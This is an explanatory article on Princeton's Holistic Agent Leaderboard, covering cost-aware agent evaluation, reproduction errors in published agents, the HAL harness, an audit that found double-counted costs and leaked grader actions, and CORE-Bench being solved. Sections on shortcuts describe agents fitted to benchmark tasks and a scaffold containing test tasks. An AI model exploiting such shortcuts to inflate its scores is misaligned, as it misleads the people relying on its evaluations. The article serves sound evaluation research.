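# The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: Princeton's cost-aware evaluation of AI agents

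## The 2024 critique: re-running published agents and counting the cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public ranking of AI agents that shows how often each agent succeeded and what it cost to run. It is run by SAgE ("Science of Agent Evaluation"), a Princeton University research group led by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. *HAL*'s front page lists 26,597 rollouts on nine benchmarks, where a rollout is one agent's attempt at one task. According to Princeton University's *SAgE* page, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and several Princeton initiatives fund the work, and OpenAI and Google supply credits for testing their own models.

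HAL grew out of *AI Agents That Matter*, in which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran several leading agents and concluded that agent rankings left out cost, rewarded agents that took shortcuts, and often rested on results that other researchers could not reproduce. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes the shared testing software the group built to try to fix these problems.

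### Agents, scaffolds and repeated attempts

An agent here means a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The older textbook definition is broader and covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including a thermostat. AI as Normal Technology's *New paper*, a post in which the Princeton authors summarized their work, treats agency as a matter of degree: a system is more agentic if its environment is more complex, if it needs less supervision, and if the model rather than a fixed program determines what happens next.

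A scaffold is the prompts, tools and control logic that a developer wraps around the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. A harness is the software that starts agents on those tasks, records their model calls and costs, and grades what they produce.

Language models are stochastic, so the same prompt can yield a wrong answer on one call and a right one on the next. A developer can therefore raise accuracy by paying for more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − q)^k. When q is 0.3, pass@10 is about 97%.

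The agent still needs a way to pick the good attempt. On programming tasks, it can run each candidate against example tests and stop at the first one that passes. The accuracy of AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's system for programming contests, rose from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A leaderboard that ranks agents only by accuracy therefore favors whoever is willing to spend the most.

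### Three published agents on HumanEval

Kapoor and colleagues tested how much this mattered on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. They chose three published agents with high reported scores and public code. All three run the model's program against the example tests in the problem statement. If the program fails, LDB debugs it, LATS explores alternative versions, and Reflexion prompts the model to "reflect" on the error before it writes another program.

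The authors compare these agents with three baselines that have almost no scaffold. Retry calls GPT-4 up to five times, until a program passes the example tests. Warming does the same but raises the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.5. Escalation starts with a small, cheap model (Llama-3 8B) and moves up through GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B to GPT-4 if the programs keep failing the tests. None of the baselines has access to the separate tests used for the final grade.

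Each agent had five runs, a run being one pass over all 164 problems. The costs are at April 2024 prices.

| Agent | Mean accuracy (range over five runs) | Mean cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% (72.0–76.2) | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% (89.0–92.1) | $2.19 |
| Warming | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
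| Retry | 92.0% (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
| LDB (Reflexion writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 88.9% (86.6–91.5) | $4.19 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes and debugs) | 93.3% (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |

No published agent was significantly more accurate than warming. LDB with GPT-4 in both roles came closest, but it cost 2.6 times as much, and LDB's developers had never tested that configuration. Reflexion and the version of LDB that its developers had reported as their best each cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Reflexion and LATS were slightly less accurate on average than GPT-4 with no scaffold, although the ranges overlap. LDB was a little cheaper than warming when GPT-3.5 debugged GPT-4's programs, but it was about two points less accurate.

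The authors expected these cost ratios to stay similar if prices changed, because nearly all the money went to GPT-4 calls. But their robustness check suggests that the ratios depend at least on the model version. With the June 2023 models, LATS cost about 93 times as much as warming. The main finding held, since the complex agents again did no better than the simple ones.

The experiment undercuts the belief, held by many researchers, that planning, reflection and debugging caused the gains on HumanEval. The papers behind that belief had not tested baselines as simple as these. Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan left open whether such designs help on harder tasks, and suggested they might on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub. HumanEval is small and easy, and in *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, the April 2024 post that first reported the experiment, they concede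 that models have probably trained on HumanEval's problems, which could inflate the baselines' scores.

The models are also those of 2024. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) added in the journal version of *AI Agents That Matter* that OpenAI's o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, outperformed GPT-4o with retry and reflection even after accounting for computation. Deliberation can therefore help when a model is trained to do it. The HumanEval result concerns scaffolds around models without that training.

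Retrying has limits of its own, and the same group worked them out a few months later. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, a paper also known as "Inference Scaling fLaws", examined what happens when the check on answers lets some wrong ones through. They had models write hundreds of programs per HumanEval problem, accepted those that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, and then ran the accepted programs on a much larger set of tests. A program that passes the first check and fails the second is a false positive. Even with unlimited retries, a model's accuracy cannot exceed the share of its accepted programs that are correct, and extra spending does nothing to that share. A weak model therefore cannot match one attempt by a strong model if

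P_strong(correct) > P_weak(correct | passes the tests).

Weaker models produced false positives at higher rates, and several of them fell below this bar when the strong model was GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues then attached a penalty to wrong answers. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computation was free. Easy problems drop out after a few tries, so later tries go to the hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. For some model families the effect was much more gradual, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They acknowledge that this weakens the support for their earlier claim about retrying. The 2024 experiment shows signs of the same problem. Escalation scored below plain GPT-4 partly because the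 cheap models sometimes wrote programs that passed the example tests but failed the final ones.

### The Pareto frontier

To compare agents on accuracy and cost together, Kapoor and colleagues plot one against the other and draw the Pareto frontier: the set of agents that no other agent, or random mix of agents, beats on both measures. The part about mixing does real work. Suppose a user sends each task to agent A with probability p and to agent B otherwise. If the two agents cost cA and cB per run, the expected cost is p·cA + (1−p)·cB, and expected accuracy follows the same rule. Anyone who has both agents can thus reach every point on the straight line between them. Take warming as A and escalation as B, with p = 0.75:

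- cost: 0.75 × $2.45 + 0.25 × $0.27 ≈ $1.91
- accuracy: 0.75 × 93.2% + 0.25 × 85.0% ≈ 91.2%

GPT-4 alone costs $1.93 and scores 89.6%. The mixture is both cheaper and more accurate, so GPT-4 alone is off the frontier, even though no single agent in the table beats it on both measures.

Such a chart gives each agent only one point, although its developer could usually have let it spend more or less. The evaluation organization METR (2026) instead plots an agent's score as a curve against spending. If the curve flattens early, the score at one fixed budget is enough. If it is still climbing, that score is less useful, a point for which METR cites Kapoor and colleagues. METR's review also includes alternatives such as the spending an agent needs to reach a given score and the extra score that additional spending buys. The five-attempt cap in retry and warming is one such fixed budget, and a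 different cap would have put those baselines elsewhere on the chart.

Once cost is on the chart, developers can optimize for it. The authors demonstrated this on HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions whose answers draw on more than one Wikipedia article. They counted a success when the agent retrieved all the right documents. They started from DSPy, a framework that improves an agent's prompts automatically, partly by adding worked examples. These examples raise accuracy but lengthen the prompt, which makes every call more expensive.

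The modified version searched for settings that combined high accuracy with short prompts. It varied the number of examples (up to eight), which examples to include, the temperature, and whether to add formatting instructions. Compared with DSPy's standard optimizers, this cut the variable cost (the cost of each further question) by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B.

Accuracy was similar in both cases. GPT-3.5 scored 50.9%, against 49.5% and 47.0% with the two standard optimizers. Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell slightly, from about 62% to 60.1%. The search has a fixed cost of a few dollars. Compared with the cheapest DSPy optimizer, it paid for itself after roughly 1,300 questions, a very small number for a product with many users. However, the test set had only 200 questions, and the error bars don't include variation from repeating the search.

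### Are dollars a scientific unit?

Dollar prices are an awkward measure for a benchmark, which needs to be stable, because they tend to fall over time, differ between providers, and favor companies with economies of scale. Researchers who want a second axis have therefore usually preferred something more stable, such as a model's number of parameters or the computation used to train it.

Kapoor and colleagues accept all of this for what they call model evaluation, where researchers want to know which change in architecture or data made a model better. But in downstream evaluation, a developer is choosing a system to build into a product and wants to know what it will cost. A measurement that ignored falling prices would be out of date.

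Stand-ins for cost can mislead such a buyer. The French company Mistral promoted its Mixtral models with a chart of accuracy against active parameters, the portion of the network that each query uses. Mixtral 8x7B appeared on that chart to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but the provider Anyscale charged twice as much for it. Because prices change, the authors recommend publishing the number of tokens (the chunks of text by which providers bill) alongside dollar costs, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current rates.

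NovelQA, which has about 2,300 questions on 88 novels, shows how a benchmark can suit one of the two purposes but not the other. An evaluator gives the model a whole novel and then asks all the questions about it at once. This is a sensible way to test how well a model handles long texts. But people who use a question-answering product will mostly ask one question at a time, and the system has to process the novel again each time.

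The authors compared this long-context method with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the passages most relevant to a question and gives the model only those. Both methods used GPT-4 and scored about 68%. Under NovelQA's procedure, the long-context method cost $99.80 and retrieval cost $52.80, a difference of about two times. For a single question on a new novel, the long-context method cost $1.12 and retrieval about 5 cents, a difference of about 22 times. A developer who relied on the benchmark would therefore underestimate retrieval's cost advantage roughly tenfold. The authors ran the experiment only once because of its cost, but a gap this wide comes mostly from how much text each method processes, not from chance.

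The distinction answers the objection better for NovelQA than for HumanEval. Whether reflection improves an agent is a scientific question, and the authors insist on controlling for cost even then, because accuracy alone can't show whether an agent is better designed or just retries more. In that setting, dollars measure how much computation each agent used. Most of the agents relied almost entirely on GPT-4, so token counts would have led to much the same conclusion.

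### Shortcuts and hold-out sets

An agent can also score well because its developer has fitted it to the test. Agent benchmarks typically have only a few hundred tasks, and a developer can write knowledge of those tasks directly into the scaffold. Even a lookup table of answers would score 100% on many of these benchmarks. The usual defense in machine learning is a hold-out set, a group of test tasks that developers never see.

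What a hold-out set should contain depends on how general the agent is meant to be, and Kapoor and colleagues distinguish four levels. A distribution-specific benchmark covers one kind of problem under fixed conditions, such as grade-school math. A task-specific benchmark also covers one kind of task, such as booking flights, but expects an agent to cope when conditions change, for instance when a booking site alters its layout. Domain-general benchmarks are meant to cover any task within a field such as web browsing, and general-purpose ones cut across fields. The more general the aim, the more the hidden tasks should differ from the visible ones. The authors surveyed 17 benchmarks in 2024 and 33 for the journal version:

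| Intended generality | What to hold out | Adequate in 2024 | Adequate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general | Entire tasks | 1 of 8 | 3 of 18 |
| General-purpose | Entire domains | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

These counts involve judgment, because many benchmark papers do not state how general the benchmark is meant to be and the authors had to guess. They were also lenient, treating a stated plan to add a suitable hold-out set as if the set already existed. Even so, 17 of the 33 benchmarks had no hold-out set and no plan for one. The group's own CORE-Bench also fell short, because its hidden tasks came from the same scientific disciplines as its visible ones.

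WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as Reddit and GitLab, illustrates the danger. STeP, the top agent on its leaderboard in 2024, scored 35.8%, over ten points ahead of the next. STeP's developers had written policies for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, to reach a user's profile on the Reddit copy, the agent adds "/user/" and the username to the web address.

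That works until the site changes its address format. Small risks also add up, since one task may use dozens of policies. If each step independently fails 2% of the time, a 30-step task succeeds only about 55% of the time. The authors hold benchmark designers responsible, rather than STeP's developers, who aimed to build reusable policies for tasks known in advance. They argue that closing off shortcuts once is easier than inspecting every agent for them. Their claim that STeP would do drastically worse on unfamiliar websites is plausible given how it works, but they did not test it.

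Benchmarks may also understate how useful agents are in practice, because most test them without human help, whereas people who use agents often correct them along the way. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which simple feedback raised GPT-4's score from 0% to over 86% on a set of hard programming problems.

### Errors in published evaluations

When the Princeton researchers re-ran these agents, they could not reproduce several published scores. LATS's developers had reported 94.4% on HumanEval, but the Princeton runs averaged 88.0%. About three points of the gap arose because the developers had graded programs on only some of HumanEval's tests. They had also dropped four problems while stating that they used all 164. Three of the four lack the example tests that such agents need. Reflexion's developers dropped the same three without reporting it, and LDB's developers wrote new tests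 for them, so the three agents' published scores came from three different versions of the benchmark.

The LDB paper reported 95.1% for LDB working on Reflexion's programs, against 75.0% for GPT-4 alone. In the re-runs, LDB scored 88.9% and GPT-4 alone scored 89.6%. LDB's developers had reused programs that Reflexion's developers had published, while the Princeton team generated new ones, which may account for some of the difference. The paper also stated that GPT-3.5 had written the code, but GPT-4 had. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, repeated this error, telling readers that GPT-3.5 in an agent loop reached 95.1%, far outperforming GPT-4. Kapoor and colleagues point out that no such result existed.

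On WebArena, part of the problem was the test environment. Its copy of Reddit limits how often a user may post, so an agent that attempts the posting tasks one after another starts to fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. This affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in STeP's evaluation, but only 2 in the evaluation of WebArena's own baseline agent. STeP's logs also include a failed task that was scored as a success. The agent was supposed to post a question about where new drivers in Pittsburgh could practice, but the site rejected the post and the agent correctly reported that it could not finish. STeP's developers had also left out eight tasks for reasons that remain unclear.

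Repeated runs would expose some of these problems, but they are expensive. The developers of the coding agent SWE-Agent set a limit of $4 per task, at which one run over the 2,000-odd tasks of SWE-bench could cost more than $8,000. This helps explain why agent papers rarely include error bars. Kapoor and colleagues blame a lack of common standards more than individual carelessness. The developers of LDB and LATS acknowledged their errors and planned corrections. Testing frameworks such as Stanford's HELM had already partly standardized the evaluation of language models on their own. Agents needed a framework that could also handle different scaffolds and live environments, which Kapoor and colleagues listed as future work in 2024.

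## The shared harness and what its standardized runs found

The Princeton group built that framework, the HAL harness, and released it as open-source software. In October 2025 Kapoor and Stroebl published a large study that used it, and a revised version of the study appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

### How the harness runs an evaluation

The harness requires an agent to provide one Python function, run(input), which takes the task data and returns the agent's answers. The benchmark supplies the tasks, any files and time limits, and the grading code. In TAU-bench Airline, for example, the tasks involve changing flight reservations for simulated customers. Because the agent and benchmark interact only through run(input), the same agent can attempt several benchmarks. Connecting a benchmark used to take up to a week of one person's work, and Kapoor and Stroebl report that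 the harness cuts this to hours.

A single command starts the evaluation. For each task, the harness copies the agent's code and the task data into a separate isolated environment, either a Docker container (a lightweight sandbox) or a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Hundreds of rollouts can then run at once, so an evaluation that would take weeks in sequence takes hours. When a rollout ends or runs out of time, the harness collects the output and deletes the machine to stop the charges. Developers debugging an agent can skip the isolation and run it on their own computer.

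Weave, a logging tool, records each model call along with its task and the number of tokens used. Agents can make these calls through LiteLLM, a library that lets the same agent use models from different companies. The harness converts tokens into dollars at list prices, and the main study used the prices of September 24, 2025. The benchmark's code then grades the answers, and the harness uploads the logs and adds the agent's accuracy and cost to the public leaderboard. The group encrypts the logs it publishes so that scrapers don't carry benchmark answers into future training data.

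Model providers caused some of the team's problems. On the day DeepSeek released a new version of its R1 model, the provider Together AI began serving that version under the old name, so evaluations from before and after the switch tested different models under the same name. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other providers, could by default send calls for the same model to copies compressed to different degrees.

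Rate limits caused a different kind of error. If a provider refused a call because the agent had made too many, and the scaffold neither retried nor reported the problem, the grader counted the result as a wrong answer. The team could modify scaffolds to prevent these failures, but it could not control which model a provider served.

### The study of 21,730 rollouts

Kapoor and Stroebl surveyed 30 agent benchmarks and chose nine from four domains. They left out a fifth domain, cybersecurity, because its benchmarks were hard to connect to the harness. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They ran three of these at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts. The study included 21,730 rollouts and cost about $40,000.

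| Benchmark | Domain | Task | Average listed cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Science | Analyze and plot data | $13 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | Handle airline requests | $49 |
| USACO | Software | Solve contest programming problems | $79 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Science | Reproduce the results of published papers | $109 |
| AssistantBench | Web | Complete long web errands | $120 |
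| SciCode | Science | Implement scientific algorithms | $203 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Software | Fix real GitHub issues | $326 |
| GAIA | Web | Answer questions that need web search | $368 |
| Online Mind2Web | Web | Operate live websites | $452 |

Most of the scaffolds came from earlier work on their respective benchmarks. The team also used its own generalist scaffold on three benchmarks, with the same tools and prompts for all three. On Online Mind2Web, it compared Browser-Use, which automates a browser, with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. The team estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, on that benchmark would cost about $20,000, so it tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead.

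### What the extra money bought

The most expensive run was rarely the most accurate. It was on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and cost for only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model, was on it most often, for seven of the nine. A very cheap model can be on the frontier with low accuracy because it has few competitors at its price. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier with 24% of the issues solved, while the best runs solved 54%.

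The frontier changes when it is measured in tokens instead of dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the dollar frontier for one of the eight benchmarks it attempted, but on the token frontier for three, so part of its poor showing on cost reflected Anthropic's prices. Prices can also change quickly, as when OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release. This supports the advice in *AI Agents That Matter* to publish token counts alongside costs.

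The choice of scaffold could also greatly change an agent's cost. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% for $1,577 with Browser-Use and 37% for $246 with SeeAct, a sixfold difference in cost from the scaffold alone. SeeAct with GPT-5 scored 42% for $171, about a ninth of the cost of Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4, but that comparison changes the model as well as the scaffold. The Claude models did better with Browser-Use, while most of the OpenAI models did better with SeeAct.

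Specialized scaffolds were usually more accurate than the generalist one, winning 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, but the generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24. The evidence comes from only two benchmarks because the team discarded its specialized scaffold for TAU-bench Airline after finding that the scaffold contained some of the test tasks. Specialized scaffolds have a less consistent advantage in later leaderboard entries. The generalist scaffold holds the top three places on GAIA, where it ran with newer models than most of those in the study.

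A model's rank on one benchmark only moderately predicted its rank on another. The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.46, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Models ranked similarly on SciCode and ScienceAgentBench (0.80), but their ranks on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench Hard were almost unrelated (0.07).

### Reasoning effort and the noise in a single run

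The study's most surprising result, according to the abstract, is "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs," but the body of the paper supports a weaker claim. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. That count includes ties, such as Claude Opus 4.1 with SWE-Agent, which solved 54% of the issues on SWE-bench Verified Mini at both settings. Even if all 21 had been decreases, the result could be due to chance, since 36 tosses of a fair coin would produce 21 or more heads about one time in five.

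The "high" setting for the Claude models was also modest, at 4,096 reasoning tokens, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what its settings mean. Extra effort clearly helped in some cases. On USACO, the leaderboard shows o4-mini at 53.1% with low effort and 64.8% with high. HAL's data suggest that more reasoning did not reliably help the models of 2025, but this may not hold for newer ones. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since found that newer models gain disproportionately from additional computation.

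Most of these comparisons rest on one run per agent, because repeating the more expensive benchmarks would have cost too much. If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n).

CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks. For an agent with 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.25/45), or about 7.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 65%. This formula treats the tasks as a random sample of similar tasks. Two agents that attempt the same tasks are easier to compare than the formula implies, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores, but each agent's score still varies from run to run.

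Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured that variation directly in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They collected 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the least random setting. HAL used only 50 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If those 50 are typical, the standard deviation between runs would be about √10 times as large, or nearly five points. Many of the gaps between neighboring agents on HAL are smaller than that.

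### Liu's audit

More runs would reduce random noise, but they would not fix mistakes in the harness. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (November 2026), Yangze Liu of Shandong University looked for such mistakes by recomputing HAL's published figures from its logs, without running any agents or calling any models. The audit found three errors.

The first inflates costs. When an agent calls a model through a wrapper library such as LiteLLM, the wrapper calls the provider's own software. Weave can log both calls, one nested inside the other, with the same response and token count. HAL's code added up every entry, so it counted these calls twice. In 70 of the 134 runs Liu examined, the reported usage was exactly double the true figure, and in 46 it was correct. Across the runs with usable data, reported costs were 36.5% too high.

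Whether a run's cost was doubled depends on the scaffold and the provider, so the error distorts cost comparisons. On SciCode, all ten runs with the simplest scaffold had correct costs, while most runs with the other two showed about twice the true amount. The leaderboard lists TAU-bench's Tool-Calling scaffold with Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort at $149.98, but the run cost $74.99. The token counts contain the same error, so comparing tokens instead of dollars does not help.

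Large cost differences remain even if the cost figures are inexact. On SciCode, the leaderboard shows the simplest scaffold with o4-mini and the tool-calling scaffold with o3 both scoring 9.2%, but the first cost $1.74 and the second $111.11. Halving the larger figure still leaves a 32-fold gap. When two agents have similar costs, it is much less certain which one belongs on the frontier.

Liu checked costs on SciCode, TAU-bench Airline, ScienceAgentBench, CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench Verified Mini. The audit did not include Online Mind2Web, the source of the ninefold cost difference between SeeAct and Browser-Use. The true ratio is about 4.6 if HAL double-counted only the more expensive of those two runs, and about 18 if it double-counted only the cheaper one.

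The second error lowered the generalist agent's scores on TAU-bench Airline. The benchmark grades a rollout only if the conversation formally ends, either when the agent transfers the customer to a human or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The generalist agent often finished its work, sent a closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually did not answer that message with the stop signal, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded a failure. Only 51% of the generalist agent's rollouts were graded, compared with 98% for Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark.

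Liu took the ungraded rollouts, replayed the agent's recorded actions in a copy of the airline's database, and applied the benchmark's grading rule. The comparison covers the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. The generalist agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%. Across the nine models run with both scaffolds, Tool-Calling's 13-point lead became a tie.

Part of the generalist agent's improvement was credit for doing nothing. Most of the gain came from tasks whose correct solution only looks up information. An agent passes these tasks whenever the database is unchanged, and the same lenient rule applies to Tool-Calling. But on tasks that require a change to the database, the generalist agent's score still rose from 28% to 33%, and all 23 newly passing rollouts contain the required change.

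The two agents tie on average across models, but the generalist agent still trailed Tool-Calling with seven of the nine. With o4-mini, for example, it rose from 18% to 38%, against 41% for Tool-Calling. Most of the seven gaps are within a few points, too small to confirm with one or two runs.

This further weakens the study's finding about reasoning effort, though it does not overturn the finding about specialized scaffolds, which came from other benchmarks. Three of the 36 comparisons used the generalist agent on TAU-bench Airline, and all three counted against higher effort. Two of them were the largest drops in the study. A change in how often the agent ended conversations properly could have produced those drops. Without these three comparisons, higher effort failed to help in 18 of 33, just over half.

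The third error affects people who study the logs. TAU-bench keeps a list of every action in a rollout. To grade the result, it resets the database and carries out the correct actions with the same code, which adds them to the same list. HAL then stored the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed a complete correct solution. A model trained on these records would be trained partly on the grader's solutions.

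Liu reported the problems on September 3, 2026. The HAL team reproduced all three, posted notices dated October 5, and confirmed the findings publicly two days later. The notices say that costs are overstated by different amounts in different rows, that the generalist agent's airline scores are a lower bound, and that users should remove the grader's actions before analyzing the logs. Liu's first report used a rule that missed 73 graded rollouts, an error Liu corrected in November.

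As of November 3, the team had not recalculated the costs. In mid-November, Princeton University's front page still listed the original costs of $171.07 and $1,577.26 for Online Mind2Web.

Liu argues that similar errors are likely elsewhere, because these came from interactions between pieces of software that were each reasonable on their own. Liu's audit of a second leaderboard, for the successor benchmark τ²-bench, supports this. Even a correct and announced update to that benchmark's grader moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Among other remedies, Liu proposes printing the share of graded rollouts beside each score. A reader who saw "30%, with 51% graded" would have known to interpret the score with caution.

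### Evidence from other evaluators

The computer an agent works on can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, describes tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources. The score was six points higher with no resource limits than with the benchmark's recommended limits strictly enforced.

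Giving agents up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and changed scores no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, the extra resources let agents succeed with approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models first installed a standard set of data-science tools and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory.

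The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt differences of less than three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench's developers later used the same method to set the resources for version 4.0. A shared harness can keep these conditions the same for every agent it runs, but HAL and a model's developer may still test on quite different machines.

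Other groups have also plotted cost frontiers. In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 scientific research problems and plotted scores against costs. They name HAL as one of the few earlier agent benchmark suites that measured cost. They avoid some of HAL's difficulties by calculating every cost from one fixed price list and recalculating all the results when they update it. They also include the discounts that providers give when an agent sends the same text repeatedly. HAL counted this text at full price in its SWE-Agent runs, which overstated their costs even apart from the double counting.

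Bragg and colleagues found, as the Princeton group had, that a model's price per token is a poor predictor of an agent's cost. Some models cost 3 to 25 times less per token than their stronger rivals, but they took more steps or got stuck in loops, and the resulting agents were less accurate and twice as expensive. A specialized agent again scored highest overall, at 53% against 44% for the best general agent, but it took much more engineering. The researchers also criticize HAL for presenting tasks in formats that suit agents built for a particular benchmark, which puts general agents at a disadvantage.

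### The pause in updates

In 2025 Kapoor and Stroebl planned to maintain HAL for two more years, adding new models and harder benchmarks. The team has since paused adding models to focus on measuring reliability, and it archived the harness's code repository in July 2026. The newest model among the front page's top results is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so the leaderboard now reflects the agents of 2025. Its cost figures could be corrected without new runs, because the published logs contain the information needed to remove the duplicate calls.

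## CORE-Bench: one benchmark from launch to solved

The Princeton group built CORE-Bench, one of HAL's nine benchmarks. At its release in September 2024, the best agent solved about a fifth of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 the group declared the benchmark solved. Much of the final jump came from a new scaffold and corrected grading, with the same model.

### What CORE-Bench asks of an agent

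CORE-Bench tests computational reproducibility, which means getting a study's published results again by running the researchers' code on their data. An agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as a model's test accuracy or the label of a line in a figure. People often fail at this too. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) analyzed a 2022 reproducibility challenge and found that participants fully reproduced only 18 of 28 machine learning papers that came with code and data.

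Checking a single paper can take hours, so Siegel and colleagues took their papers from CodeOcean, a site where researchers publish code and data together in a form that already runs. They narrowed 5,090 projects to 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, and kept half for testing. The code had to be in Python or R, run in under 45 minutes and give nearly the same results each time. Each paper yields three tasks, for 270 in total. The three tasks have the same questions, but the agent gets progressively less help.

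| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do | Best score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output | 60.0% |
| Medium | Instructions and a Dockerfile, a recipe for rebuilding the software environment | Run the code in Docker, then find the answers | 57.8% |
| Hard | The code, the data and a README file | Install everything, work out how to run the code, then find the answers | 21.5% |

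HAL uses the 45 Hard tasks from the test half. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly, and each task has at least one question that is hard to guess, such as one with a numerical answer.

Some programs give slightly different numbers on each run. To allow for this, the team ran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of one more run 95% of the time. For n runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the interval is

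x̄ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n),

where t comes from Student's t distribution. With three runs t is 4.30, so the interval extends about five standard deviations to each side. But if all three runs give the same number, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. This was the usual case, because only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary.

The best agent in 2024 was CORE-Agent running GPT-4o. The team built it from AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, by adding a check on the answer format and a few hints, such as working out which packages the code needs before running it. Without these changes, AutoGPT scored 6.7% on the Hard level. Agents often got stuck trying to install the same library again and again. Raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task increased GPT-4o's score only from 26% to 31% on the training papers.

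### From 42% to 95%

In late November 2025 the HAL team published results for Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model. It solved 19 of the 45 tasks, or 42%, with a version of CORE-Agent that the team had rebuilt to make switching models easy. The older Opus 4.1 had scored 51% with the same scaffold.

Within days, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, sent the team a scaffold that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With it, Opus 4.5 solved 35 tasks, or 78%, under the same automatic grading. The listed cost fell from $169 to $87, but Liu later found double counting in HAL's costs, so the relative saving is uncertain.

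Carlini had also noticed that the grader was rejecting correct answers. The team spent three days checking and found faults in nine tasks. When the three manual runs had given identical results, the grader rejected answers that differed from them only by a tiny rounding error. Other questions were ambiguous, and the grader rejected answers based on some valid readings. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers on eight of these tasks by hand and marked them all correct. It removed the ninth because the paper's code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works.

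Kapoor announced the revised score of 95% on December 3, 2025, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. That is 42 of the 44 remaining tasks, which matches the two failures Kapoor reported. The eight regraded tasks cannot all have been new passes, because adding them to the earlier 35 would give 43. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows a hand-checked score only for this run, so 78% is the right figure for comparing it with other agents.

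The faults had gone unnoticed because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them. Kapoor concluded that the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark often reflect bugs in the grading, and that someone should check them by hand. Anthropic similarly advises in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a task is probably broken if a leading model attempts it many times and always fails.

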